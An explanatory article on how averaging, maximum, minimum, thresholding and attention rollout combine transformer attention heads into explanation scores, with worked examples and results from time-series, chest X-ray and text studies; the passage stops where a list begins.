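# How Combining Attention Heads Changes What an Attention Explanation Says

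## What is an attention explanation, and why must heads be combined?

A transformer is a neural network that processes its input as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words in a text, or small square patches in an image. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. The transformer's central operation is *attention*, in which each position in the sequence draws information from other positions. The *attention weight*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a position draws from another, and each position's weights add up to 1.

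An *attention explanation* is a set of scores, one for each token or patch, computed from attention weights and meant to measure how much each one mattered to the output. The scores are usually shown as a heat map. In a negative film review, for example, the word "waste" might have the darkest shade.

Attention weights are appealing largely because the model already computes them for every prediction. But each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, units that run in parallel, each with its own attention pattern and output. Anyone who wants one score per token must choose an *aggregation rule*, an operation such as averaging that turns the patterns of many heads into one set of scores, because the model has no such rule of its own.

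### Inside one head

Every token enters a layer as a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues). A head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The dot product of position *i*'s query with position *j*'s key is a single number, and the larger it is, the more *i* attends to *j*. The value is the content that *j* passes on.

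To turn the dot products into weights, the head divides them by the square root of the query's length, $d_k$, and applies the *softmax*, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ helps with training, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish. The weights the softmax produces form the head's attention matrix, $A$, which has one row for each attending position and one column for each attended position. In models that write text from left to right, a mask sets every weight on a later token to zero.

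Suppose a language model has to continue "the dogs near the gate" with "are" or "is". In one head, using invented numbers, the scaled scores from the last position are 2 for "dogs", 1 for "gate" and 0 for the other three tokens. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and three ones, which sum to 13.11. Dividing by that sum gives weights of 0.56 for "dogs", 0.21 for "gate" and 0.08 for each of the others. Suppose also that values have only two components, (1, 0) for "dogs", (0, 1) for "gate" and (0, 0) for the rest. The weighted sum of the values is then (0.56, 0.21). The head multiplies this short vector by an output matrix, which restores it to full length. The result is the *head output*, which the head adds to the model's running representation at that position.

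### What the layer does with its heads

Transformer code usually stacks the weighted values of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this equals a plain sum. Cut the output matrix into blocks, one per head, and the layer's output at position *i* is

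$$\sum_{h} W_O^{h} \sum_j A^{h}_{ij}\, W_V^{h} x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position *j*, $W_V^h$ the matrix that makes head *h*'s values, and $W_O^h$ that head's own slice of the output matrix.

In this formula, each $A^h$ is multiplied by its own head's $W_V$ and $W_O$ before the heads are summed, so the mean of the attention matrices never appears. If every head had the same product $W_O W_V$, it could be factored out of the sum, and averaging the patterns would lose no information about the layer's output. Trained heads do not generally share that product, so two heads can put equal weight on the same token and have quite different effects.

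If the example had a second head with the scores reversed (0.21 on "dogs" and 0.56 on "gate"), averaging the two patterns would give both words 0.39. But the model will still lean towards "are" if the first head's slice of the output matrix turns "dogs" into evidence for a plural verb, while the second head's slice carries no information about number and only helps determine the topic. Averaging is therefore the explainer's choice, as is any other rule for combining heads.

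Vaswani and colleagues gave the transformer several attention heads because a single head averages over the positions it attends to, and so has trouble picking up different kinds of information from different places. Averaging the heads' attention matrices afterwards is a different operation, but it produces something close to the single blurred head that the design was meant to avoid.

### A thousand patterns for one input

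The encoder of the original transformer, the half that reads the source sentence, had six layers of eight heads, which produced 48 attention patterns for each input. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open-weight language model, has 32 layers of 32 heads, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and so produces 1,024. The largest model in the same family has 126 layers of 128 heads and produces 16,128. Llama's heads share keys and values to save memory, in groups of four in the 8B model and sixteen in the largest, but each head has its own queries and therefore its own pattern.

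For a prompt of 100 tokens, the mask allows over five million weights across the 1,024 matrices. Explainers usually begin by keeping one row of each matrix. In a classifier, this is the row for a special summary token that the model uses to make its decision. In a text generator, the natural choice is the row for the last position. The remaining 102,400 weights must still be reduced to 100 scores, one per token.

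*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) distinguishes combining heads within a layer from combining layers. The two require different mathematics. Heads in a layer process the same input in parallel, and their outputs add. Layers run in sequence, so a later layer attends to positions that already hold mixtures of many tokens.

*Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) measured how much this mixing matters in BERT, a widely studied language model from Google. It compared attention weights with an estimate of where each head's output came from. The estimate used gradients, which are the rates at which an output changes with a small change in an input. When the estimate was traced to the vectors that entered the head directly, its correlation with the attention weights was above 0.85 in 90% of heads. When it was traced back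 to the original words, it was different and much more evenly spread, especially after the fourth layer. A late head's weight on position 7 therefore accurately reflects its use of the vector at that position, but that vector may by then have little to do with the seventh word.

*Attention rollout* is the best-known fix. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer, mix the result in equal parts with an identity matrix, and multiply the matrices of successive layers. The identity matrix stands for the residual connection, which carries each position's vector around the attention step unchanged. They tested rollout on a small transformer with six layers of eight heads, trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, by comparing final-layer scores with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation was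 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Both versions averaged the heads in the same way, so the whole gain came from the treatment of layers. The gain was much smaller for DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, on film-review sentiment, where the correlation with input gradients rose from 0.09 to 0.13.

Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads "for simplicity" and noted that one could also follow each head separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents averaging the heads as part of rollout.

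### Individuality and input-specificity

How much an aggregation rule can throw away depends on how far the heads differ. *Individuality* here means how far one head's explanation differs from those of the other heads on the same input. A common yardstick is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of weights $p$ and $q$ with their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac12 \sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

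The divergence is 0 for identical patterns and about 0.69 for patterns with no overlap. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) uses it to measure how much the heads in each layer differ in where they attend. The two invented heads above have a divergence of only 0.09, even though they rank "dogs" and "gate" in opposite order, so two heads with a low divergence can still lead a reader to different conclusions.

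*Input-specificity* is how much an explanation differs from one input to another. It can be present without individuality among the heads, and vice versa. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* describes heads that attend almost entirely to the previous token. Such a head differs greatly from one that links verbs to their subjects, but its attention matrix is nearly the same diagonal stripe for every sentence. Conversely, if every head in a layer attended to the one emotionally loaded word in each review, the heads would have no individuality, but the explanation would change completely from review to review.

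The distinction matters most after the heads have been combined. A single set of scores has no individuality to measure, but it can still be more or less specific to its input. If the scores look alike for every input, they don't explain any particular prediction. One possible cause is the mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in left-to-right models, the mask by itself biases rollout towards the earliest tokens, whatever those tokens are.

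### Ablation and faithfulness

Neither property shows that an explanation is right. Showing that requires an intervention such as *ablation*, which means removing or masking an input or a component and measuring how the output changes. In their blanking-out test, Abnar and Zuidema ablated inputs by replacing each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe the two standard ways to ablate a head instead, which are setting its output to zero and replacing its output with the average over a dataset. Using the average disrupts the model less, since a zero may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

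*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation's scores match what influences the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive account of the reasons. If the account is unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no account. They therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human approval.

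The usual tests of faithfulness rely on ablation. *Comprehensiveness* is the change in the output when the top-scoring tokens are removed, and *sufficiency* is how closely the output matches the original when only those tokens remain. Both tests assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. It fails when the input is redundant. If two words carry the same clue, removing either one changes little, so each looks unimportant alone. Kadem and Zheng note that the same thing happens with heads. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since no summary of a large model is likely to pass every test. It is sensible to compare aggregation rules this way too.

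### The dispute over attention as explanation

A well-known debate in 2019 concerned whether attention weights are faithful. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with one attention layer on top. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should produce different predictions. Neither held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on film reviews and around 0.1 on telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. A deliberate search frequently found weights that had almost no overlap with the originals but kept the prediction within 0.01 of its original value.

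Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers. In about 84 to 90% of cases across four datasets, neither removing the most-attended item nor removing a random one changed the decision. When exactly one of the two removals changed it, it was usually the removal of the most-attended item. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, and often a worse one than gradients.

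Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights, because it chose weights separately for each text, detached from the network that had learned to produce them. They also found that attention hardly mattered on some of the datasets. Making all the weights equal lowered a news classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights there could prove little. They then trained whole models to produce weights that differed from the ordinary ones, and used these weights to guide a simpler classifier. On film reviews the classifier scored 0.700 with these weights and 0.905 with the ordinary ones, though on one medical dataset these weights did just as well. They wrote that attention gives "an explanation; not the explanation".

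That seems a fair conclusion to the original argument, but it settles little about transformers. The networks in these experiments had one set of weights per attention layer, so there was no need to choose between heads. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed the later literature in *Is Attention Explanation?*, found few studies of multi-head attention and called for more.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to a transformer, DistilBERT, in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. They first had to choose a way to combine its attention, and they chose rollout. Its rank correlations with five other explanation methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27 across five datasets. Several of those methods barely agreed with one another either; on one dataset, the correlation between two of them was 0.003. The low correlations for attention could therefore come from the weights themselves,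 the rule that combined them, or the other methods, and testing only one rule cannot show which.

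## What do averaging, taking the maximum and other fixed rules keep and lose?

The simplest aggregation rules are fixed formulas, which use only the attention weights and treat every model and every input alike. Let $a_t^h$ be the weight that head $h$ gives to token $t$ in the row the explainer has kept, and let $H$ be the number of heads. The score $s_t$ of token $t$ is then one of these:

- **Mean:** $s_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h a_t^h$
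- **Sum:** $s_t = \sum_h a_t^h$
- **Maximum:** $s_t = \max_h a_t^h$
- **Minimum:** $s_t = \min_h a_t^h$
- **Single head:** $s_t = a_t^k$ for one chosen head $k$
- **Thresholding:** $s_t = \sum_h w_h\,[a_t^h \ge \tau_h]$, where the bracket equals 1 if the weight reaches the head's threshold $\tau_h$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_h$ sets how much head $h$ counts

Lopardo and colleagues call the mean and the maximum the two most common choices, and warn that they can give very different explanations. Four tokens are enough to see why. Suppose a sentiment classifier with three heads processes "not a good film", with these invented weights:

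| | not | a | good | film | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Head C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Mean (rounded) | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 3.00 |
| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.65 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The mean ranks "good" first, the maximum ranks "not" first and the minimum ranks "film" first.

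### Broad agreement, one strong head or unanimity

The mean favours tokens that many heads attend to. "Good" ranks first because heads B and C both give it 0.45. The mean keeps the total attention each token receives but loses which heads it came from. "Good" would have the same score if one head had given it 0.98 and the other two had given it 0.

The mean also gives extra weight to duplicated heads. Head C is identical to head B, and if the explainer leaves it out, the mean for "not" rises to 0.375 while the mean for "good" falls to 0.265, so "not" ranks first. Whether C should be left out depends on whether it adds anything to the model's computation, which we can't tell from the attention weights alone. The maximum and minimum stay the same however many copies of a head there are.

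The sum is the mean multiplied by the number of heads, so both give the same ranking. *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2023) therefore tests the sum and the maximum but not the mean. The sum and the mean stop being interchangeable once the explainer adds a term that doesn't scale with the number of heads, such as the identity matrix in attention rollout. With twelve heads, the identity matrix supplies half of each row's total when added to the mean, but only a thirteenth when added to the sum.

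Taking the maximum gives a token a high score if any one head attends to it strongly. "Not" scores 0.70 although two of the three heads give it almost no weight, which is useful if head A is the one that handles negation. But the maximum also keeps high scores from heads with a routine function. A head that attends almost entirely to the previous token gives that token a score near 1 in every text, and keeping that score makes the explanation less specific to the input.

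Maximum scores usually sum to more than 1, because each token gets the highest weight that any head assigns it. The total is 1 only if all the heads are identical, and it can be as high as $H$ if the heads attend to entirely different tokens. With two different patterns, as here, the excess over 1 is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. The extra 0.65 therefore measures how much the heads differ. Explainers often rescale the scores to sum to 1, which preserves the ranking of tokens but loses this measure.

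A single head can push a token's minimum score close to zero, so a token scores well only if every head gives it some weight. "Film" has the highest score, 0.12, although it ranks second in every head. The article "a" comes second, ahead of "good" and "not", because all three heads give it 0.10. With dozens of heads, almost every token is likely to get almost no weight from at least one head, and the differences between minimum scores can be tiny.

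Choosing a single head gives a pattern of scores that the model computed, while a mean or a maximum may give one that it didn't. But head A alone would point to "not" and head B alone to "good", so the explainer needs a reason beyond the patterns themselves for choosing one head over the other.

### Thresholds

Thresholding records whether each weight is large by some standard and discards most other detail. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, use it for image classifiers because they are concerned that averaging lets heads with flat patterns dilute strong ones. They set each head's threshold at the mean of its values plus $K$ standard deviations, then turn every value that reaches the threshold into 1 and every other value into 0. They add up the heads, counting each in proportion to its largest value to bring out the heads with the strongest responses.

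They apply this to whole matrices that already combine several layers, but the arithmetic also works on the four-token example. With $K = 1$, the threshold is 0.51 for head A and 0.43 for heads B and C, so only "not" survives in A and only "good" in B and C. "Good" therefore scores 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90, "not" scores 0.70, and the other two tokens score zero. Lowering $K$ to 0.5 reduces the threshold for B and C to 0.34, so "film" also passes and rises from zero to tie with "good" for first place at 0.90.

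The method also filters flat heads less strictly than its purpose suggests. Each threshold depends on the head's own spread, so a head with weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 still has a "peak" that passes at $K = 1$. Only the weighting by largest value limits this head's influence.

Schwenke and Atzmueller, who work with time series such as sensor readings, apply two thresholds to the combined attention scores because they think moderately attended points can hold partial information. They keep readings that score above the upper threshold and drop those below the lower one. They replace each run of readings in between with a single point at the run's centre, with the run's median value. They set the thresholds as fractions of the average or largest score, and say it is still unclear how to find good values, so a person has to tune them for each problem.

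A cruder version is the *discard ratio*, the fraction of the smallest attention values to throw away. OpenXAI Project's software tool *attn rollout* sets it to 0.9 by default and lets the user combine heads by mean, maximum or minimum, with minimum as the default. Discarding most of the values makes the map crisper, but the result can still be useless. Khodorivsko and Spigler (2024), in *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images*, made maps with all three rules and a discard ratio of 0.8. The highlights often fell in the middle of plain sky or an evenly coloured field, and the maps for the model's most confident predictions were no more informative than those for its least confident ones.

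### The order of combining heads and layers

In a model with several layers, the explainer must also decide whether to combine heads or layers first. The order makes no difference if both steps use the sum or both use the maximum, but it does if one step uses the sum and the other uses the maximum.

Take one entry of the attention matrix, the weight that one position gives to another, in a model with two layers of two heads:

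| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Maximum over heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum over layers | 0.7 | 0.7 | |

Taking the maximum over heads in each layer and then summing over layers gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Summing over layers before taking the maximum over heads gives 0.7. The first method's result is never smaller than the second's, because the first method can use a different head in each layer, while the second uses the same head number in every layer.

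That restriction is hard to justify because the numbering of heads in a standard transformer is arbitrary. If someone swapped the two heads in layer 2, along with their slices of the output matrix, the model would compute the same function. But the sums over layers would become 1.2 and 0.2, and the final score would rise from 0.7 to 1.2. A rule that combines heads within each layer first doesn't have this problem.

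Schwenke and Atzmueller define eight ways to combine attention, starting with either heads or layers and using the sum or the maximum at each step. Only six give different results, because the order doesn't matter when both steps use the same rule. They tested only the four that combine heads first, because those had done better in their earlier work and testing all eight would have taken too long.

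### Attention rollout, step by step

Adding up layers ignores the mixing of tokens from one layer to the next, which attention rollout, the method of Abnar and Zuidema, tries to track. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. Average the attention matrices of all the heads in each layer, which gives one matrix $\bar A_l$ for layer $l$.
2. Add the identity matrix $I$ and halve the result: $\hat A_l = \tfrac12 \bar A_l + \tfrac12 I$.
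3. Multiply the matrices of successive layers, with the latest on the left: $R = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2 \hat A_1$.
4. Keep the row for the position that produces the output, such as the summary token.

The second step accounts for the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema write the vectors after attention as $V + \bar A V = (\bar A + I)V$. The rows of $\bar A + I$ sum to 2, and halving them makes them sum to 1 again. This normalization gives the residual connection and the attention output equal weight, but in a real model the attention output may be much smaller or larger than the vector it is added to.

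The third step multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to the output position, then sums over the paths. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows this by writing out one entry of the matrix product. Suppose a two-layer model has only a summary token and the word "good". After step 2, the summary token in layer 2 takes 0.7 from its own position and 0.3 from the position of "good". In layer 1, the summary token took 0.4 from "good", and the position of "good" kept 0.8 of itself. The rollout score for "good" is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52. The first product is what the summary token took from "good" in layer 1 and kept in layer 2, and the second is what it took from the position of "good" in layer 2. The summary token's own score is the remaining 0.48. According to PyHealth, a software library for health-care models, rollout scores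 always sum to one because each row of every matrix in the product does.

That guarantee fails if the explainer replaces the mean in step 1. The maximum scores for "not a good film" total 1.65, so adding them to an identity row that totals 1 makes attention 62% of the mixture and the residual connection 38%. With the minimum, attention makes up only 26%. The OpenXAI Project code rescales each row to sum to one after adding the identity, but the split stays uneven. Switching from mean to minimum in such software therefore changes both which heads' weights are kept and how strongly every token appears to keep its own content.

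Abnar and Zuidema also proposed *attention flow*, which changes how weights combine across layers. It treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the most that could flow from a token to the output, so the narrowest pipe limits each path. By the third layer of their six-layer model, its rank correlation with the effect of blanking out words was 0.70, compared with 0.51 for rollout, but the two were level by the last layer. Attention flow is much slower on long inputs because its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square.

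### What rollout assumes about pairs of heads

Multiplying averages has a consequence that the four steps don't make obvious. For two layers with $H$ heads each, leaving out the identity for a moment,

$$\bar A_2 \bar A_1 = \Big(\frac1H\sum_g A_2^g\Big)\Big(\frac1H\sum_h A_1^h\Big) = \frac{1}{H^2}\sum_g\sum_h A_2^g A_1^h$$

Every pairing of a later head $g$ with an earlier head $h$ has the same coefficient in the sum, $1/H^2$. With twelve heads per layer, there are 144 pairings, each with a coefficient of 1/144.

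The model doesn't treat pairings equally. Elhage and colleagues show that when information passes through two heads in turn, the pair acts like a single "virtual" head with the pattern $A_2^g A_1^h$. But this virtual head also has its own weight matrix, the product of the two heads' matrices. If $W^h$ stands for $W_O^h W_V^h$, which turns a vector at one position into what head $h$ adds at another, the amount that travels through all the pairs to position $i$ is

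$$\sum_g \sum_h \sum_j \big(A_2^g A_1^h\big)_{ij}\; W_2^g W_1^h\, x_j$$

The formula holds the attention patterns fixed and leaves out the other parts of the layers. Rollout drops the factor $W_2^g W_1^h$. For example, an earlier head might copy the fact that "dogs" is plural to the position of "near", and a later head might attend to "near" but extract only information about the topic. The product of their weight matrices is then close to zero, so almost no information about number gets through. Rollout still assigns "dogs" the full product of the two attention weights, as it would if the later head had used the information about number.

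Elhage and colleagues measure how well two heads connect by taking the size of the product matrix and dividing by the sizes of the two separate matrices:

$$\frac{\lVert W_2^g W_1^h\rVert}{\lVert W_2^g\rVert\,\lVert W_1^h\rVert}$$

In a small two-layer language model made only of attention, they found no significant connection of this kind between any pair of heads. The diagram of these scores later needed a correction because of a software bug, but an ablation pointed the same way: removing everything that passed through two heads in sequence made little difference to the model's predictions. Expanding the rollout formula for two layers gives

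$$\hat A_2 \hat A_1 = \tfrac14\big(I + \bar A_1 + \bar A_2 + \bar A_2\bar A_1\big)$$

so rollout would assign a quarter of its total score to a route that this model barely used. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such routes matter more in larger models, so the result can't simply be carried over to them.

In that two-layer model, earlier heads mattered mainly because they changed where later heads attended. One first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, which marked each position with the word before it. Later heads used these marks to continue repeated phrases. After "Mr Dursley" has appeared once, a later head at the next "Mr" can find "Dursley" by its mark and predict it again. Rollout gives the first "Mr" some credit, since the two attention patterns lead back to it. But it computes that credit as if the content of "Mr" had been copied forward through "Dursley", when the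 first "Mr" actually helped the later head find "Dursley".

Each added layer multiplies the number of paths through a model. At each layer, a path can go through any head or through the residual connection, so a model with twelve layers of twelve heads has about 23 trillion paths, and rollout includes them all. Rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight at each layer, so a path goes through attention in six of the twelve layers on average, and the path that avoids attention entirely gets 1/4,096 of the total weight. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) warns that accumulating influence through all paths can produce noisy or diffuse maps in which the critical tokens are hard to find.

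Some researchers keep the heads separate. *EEGChaT* (2025), which analyses recordings from electrodes inside the brain, objects that averaging assumes all heads are equally important, and computes a separate rollout for each head number. Ayyar and colleagues do the same before applying their thresholds. This preserves differences between heads that averaging would blur, but it links each head only to the head with the same number in the next layer. *EEGChaT* hypothesises that heads with the same number learn related features in different layers. Without evidence for this, the links depend on arbitrary numbering, as a sum over layers does.

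Abnar and Zuidema had suggested a more cautious way to follow a single head. They multiply the head's attention matrix by an ordinary rollout of all the layers below, because information from different heads mixes between layers. The result doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered, but it keeps heads separate only in the top layer and still averages them in every layer below.

### No negative contributions

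Attention weights are never negative, so their means, sums, maxima, minima and thresholded counts can't be negative either, and neither can the products in rollout. This means none of these rules can show that a token counted against the prediction. If the classifier labels "not a good film" negative, "good" probably pushed toward positive, but the mean puts it at the top of the list without marking it as opposing evidence.

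Rollout also doesn't depend on which answer we want to explain. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, it estimates how much each image patch contributes to the summary token, regardless of which class scores highest. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, it would give the same map for "dog" and "cat". *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains models that generate text about images, uses rollout as a baseline but criticises it for failing to capture how attention directly influences predictions.

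Lopardo and colleagues explained one prediction of a small, single-layer sentiment classifier using the mean and the maximum over heads, four gradient-based scores, and LIME, which deletes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. All seven methods marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only the mean and the maximum ranked "popular" first. Only LIME and the score that multiplies the gradient by the input showed any word as a negative contribution. The mean and the maximum probably agree because both are computed from the same attention weights. The example is one hand-picked text, so it doesn't show how often these two rules agree with each other but differ from every other method.

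They also compared mean attention with LIME on one negative review, averaging only the first-layer heads of a model with six layers of six heads. The correlation was −0.42, but rose to 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. On that review, the averaged attention reflected fairly well how much each word mattered, but didn't show in which direction the word pushed the prediction.

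## How much does the choice of rule change explanations of trained models?

To measure how a rule changes real explanations, researchers have to compute a trained model's attention once for each input, then combine the heads in several ways. Few have done this. The broadest comparisons date from 2022 and 2023 and used classifiers far smaller than current language models. More recent comparisons mostly concern images. In nearly all of them, something else changed along with the rule for combining heads, such as a threshold or the treatment of layers, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate.

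### Time series: the rule and the threshold

Schwenke and Atzmueller used 37 public time series datasets. They converted each reading to one of three or five symbols, from very low to very high, and trained transformers with two layers of 8 or 16 heads, or five layers of 6 heads. They completed 170 experiments, but the transformer exceeded 75% accuracy in only 38. Because attention explains little about a model that hasn't learned its task, the figures below come from those 38 experiments unless stated otherwise.

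They compared the four combinations of the maximum and the sum that combine heads first. Their first test reduces the combined matrix to one score per reading, again by the maximum or the sum. It then applies the two thresholds described earlier, fills the gaps by interpolation, and trains a new transformer on the simplified series. If the new model is almost as accurate as the original, the remaining readings hold enough information for the task. This doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful to the original model, because the new model may rely on readings that the original ignored.

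They report mainly the two extremes, which use the maximum at every step or the sum at every step. The last column of this table is how often the new model's predictions on test data matched the original's:

| Upper and lower threshold | Rule | Readings removed | Accuracy lost (points) | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.83 × average score | Maximum | 56% | 11.1 | 77% |
| | Sum | 48% | 7.1 | 82% |
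| 1.25 and 0.67 × average score | Maximum | 70% | 10.2 | 77% |
| | Sum | 92% | 26.6 | 62% |
| 1/2 and 1/3 × largest score | Maximum | 58% | 16.6 | 72% |
| | Sum | 4% | 4.4 | 87% |

With the sum, the share of readings removed ranges from 4% to 92%, depending only on the thresholds. This is probably because adding up many weights evens them out, so most scores are close to the average. Almost all of them then exceed half the largest score, and the third pair of thresholds removes almost nothing. With the second pair, every score between 0.67 and 1.25 times the average counts as moderate, so a series with flat scores can be reduced to a few points, one for each run of moderate readings. The maximum leaves the scores more spread out, so the amount removed varies much less with the thresholds.

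Accuracy alone can't show which rule is better, because a model that keeps 96% of its data will lose less accuracy than one that keeps 42%. Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore ranked eight variants on accuracy and data reduction together, over all 170 experiments, with 1 as the best rank. With the first pair of thresholds, the maximum averaged 3.4 and the sum 5.5. With the second pair the order reversed, with the maximum at 5.4 and the sum at 3.2. The number of heads and layers made little difference to these ranks. Schwenke and Atzmueller had not found the reversal in their earlier study, which used fewer datasets.

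The complexity of the simplified series followed the same pattern. One of the complexity measures counts how often the slope of a series changes. This count fell by 43% for the maximum and 36% for the sum with the first pair of thresholds, by 67% and 92% with the second, and by 39% and 3% with the third. By this measure, the sum gave the simpler series with the second pair, and the maximum did with the other two.

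Their second test has no threshold. For each class, they add up the attention each pair of symbols receives at each pair of positions across the training data, and store the totals in a large lookup table. They classify a new series by looking up its pairs and adding the entries. This classifier was 5.0 points less accurate than the transformer when they used the maximum for both heads and layers, and 4.3 points less accurate when they used the sum for both. The two mixed rules were between these.

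The totals in the table depend heavily on how often each pair of symbols occurs, regardless of the attention it gets, so the small difference between the rules there doesn't show that the choice is unimportant. Dividing each total by the number of occurrences gives the attention values more influence, and the losses then grew to 16.2 points for the maximum and 12.2 for the sum. The results also varied widely between datasets, with standard deviations of 13 to 26 points, so even this larger gap is weak evidence in favor of the sum.

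### Does the combined explanation still depend on the input?

Schwenke and Atzmueller also measured how far apart the combined matrices lie, which bears directly on input-specificity. They trained five models per setting, each on a different part of the data, and sampled three test series per class. The distance between two matrices is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. They averaged it over three kinds of pair:

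| Rule for heads, then layers | Same input, different models | Same model, inputs of the same class | Same model, inputs of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, maximum | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Maximum, sum | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.35 |
| Sum, maximum | 2.71 | 2.50 | 2.93 |
| Sum, sum | 3.86 | 3.75 | 4.34 |

The distances grow down the table largely because sums are larger than maxima, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In every row, inputs of different classes are 16 to 20% further apart than inputs of the same class. The combined explanations are therefore somewhat specific to the input, and a small part of that is specific to the class.

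Retraining the model changed explanations almost as much as switching to an input of another class did. With the maximum over heads, the explanation of one input changed about three quarters as much between models as explanations did between classes within a model. With the sum over heads, it changed around 90% as much. Over all 170 experiments, including those with poor models, retraining changed the summed explanations slightly more than switching classes did, which never happened with the maximum.

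The explanations may still be faithful, since two models trained on different data may really use different readings. But a heat map for one input describes only one model, and can't safely be taken as an account of what matters in the data. The advantage of the maximum is tentative, because the standard deviations are about as large as the averages.

### Chest X-rays: a simpler map, but hardly a more faithful one

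Image classifiers provide a more direct test, because the experimenter can hide parts of the picture and run the original model again. Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, trained a transformer to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, other infections and healthy lungs, with an accuracy of 95%. They applied attention rollout to 300 test images, with three rules for combining the heads in each layer:

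| Rule for heads | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Complexity (lower is simpler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.11 ± 0.09 | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.06 |
| Minimum | 0.11 ± 0.09 | 0.08 ± 0.04 | 0.63 ± 0.31 |
| Maximum, lowest 99% discarded | 0.10 ± 0.08 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.16 ± 0.12 |

Faithfulness here is the correlation between the scores of a set of image regions and the change in the model's output when those regions are removed. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, and complexity measures how much of the map exceeds a fixed threshold. Averaging the heads highlighted the entire image, which doesn't help a radiologist. Komorowski and colleagues took the maximum instead because it gave much simpler explanations of comparable quality.

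The row for the maximum, however, combines two changes. As earlier recommended, they discarded the lowest 99% of attention values after taking the maximum, but they report no average with the same discarding, which might have produced an equally sparse map. The table is good evidence that rollout needs some kind of filter on these images, but it gives little support for combining that filter with a maximum.

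The faithfulness scores are also hard to tell apart from noise. Rollout gives one map for all classes, so a negative correlation might mean that the map fits a different class. The scores therefore use the absolute value of each correlation, which means that even a map unrelated to the model would average above zero. On the same images, a method that adds gradient information to attention scored 0.16, which is 0.05 or 0.06 higher than rollout. That difference is much larger than the 0.01 between the three rules for combining heads.

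### Text: choosing a rule for every decision

If no fixed rule wins everywhere, one could try many and keep whichever works best on the text at hand. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, automated this for text classifiers. For each input, their method takes five steps:

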